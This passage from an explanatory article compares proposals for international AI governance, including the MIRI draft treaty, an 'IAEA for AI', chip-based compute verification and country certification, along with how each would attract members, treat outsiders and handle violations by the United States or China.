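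The signatories of the call can disagree about how dangerous AI is in general, which may be why it attracted more support than a detailed treaty would. But governments would find specific bans hard to enforce. To check compliance with a ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches, inspectors would need to know what armies do in secret command posts. For a ban on systems that can copy themselves, they would have to establish what a model is capable of, which they can't yet do reliably. The MIRI draft avoids this second problem by limiting computation, which is easier to measure, but it would also forbid many harmless models.

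Plans for an "IAEA for AI" propose an international body to check AI projects. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how developers used them. Gomes also wants a body with a role like the IAEA's, but he would use it to make open-weight models safer instead of keeping them from poorer countries. Under his plan, chips would produce a verifiable record of large computing jobs, and any chip that didn't could do only a limited amount of computing. Governments would have to spread the necessary hardware throughout the world, and older chips without it would remain in use for years.

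In 2023, the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed another model, in which an agency would certify countries instead of companies by checking whether each government properly enforced common standards on its own developers. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Similarly, in aviation, an airline from a country with poor safety oversight can lose access to foreign airports. The inspectors would need to see less of each company's work, but they would have to trust the national regulators. A government that wanted to cheat could order its regulator to ignore violations.

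### Joining, staying out and cheating

These proposals differ most in how they would attract members, treat outsiders and stop violations:

| Proposal | What members gain | What happens to outsiders | Who can stop a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Assurance about rivals, security, access to AI for permitted uses | No AI chips, sanctions, disruption of dangerous projects | The coalition; in practice the United States and China |
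| Red lines call | A promise that others accept the same bans | Governments would have to decide | Governments would have to decide |
| OpenAI's agency | Common safety standards | Not specified | The agency can restrict use, if states back it |
| Country certification | Trade and access to chips | Members refuse their AI-related goods and may refuse them chips | Members, by withdrawing certification and trade |

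A country without frontier developers would give up little by joining the MIRI coalition, at least for now, and Scher and colleagues propose offering it AI infrastructure in return. The governments consulted by the UN wanted AI capacity of their own, so the appeal of this offer depends on how much infrastructure they would get and on whose terms. Countries that have invested heavily in building models, such as France and the United Arab Emirates, would lose more by joining and are more likely than the poorest countries to hold out.

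Outsiders could do without certification or ignore sanctions if another country still sold them chips. The United States and its partners now control the supply of the best chips, but China makes its own and could sell them to countries that the United States had cut off. Excluding outsiders therefore works much better if both powers take part. This is a stronger reason to begin with the United States and China than the speed of their talks, and it applies even if the goal is for every country to join eventually.

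None of the proposals deals well with a violation by the United States or China. If the IAEA finds that a country has broken its nuclear commitments, it can report this to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. In the MIRI coalition, they would be the only two members of the Executive Council, so neither could outvote the other. The other country would be left with pressure or sabotage, and sabotage would risk war.

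Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle provide a peaceful penalty by promising to stop deliveries of chips and chipmaking machines to any member that broke the agreement. Stopping deliveries could slow down even the United States, though the chips it already had would keep running. Taiwan and South Korea seem unlikely to carry out the threat against the United States while they rely on American troops or weapons for their defence. The threat would add little against China, because the United States and its partners already withhold their best chips and machines from it.
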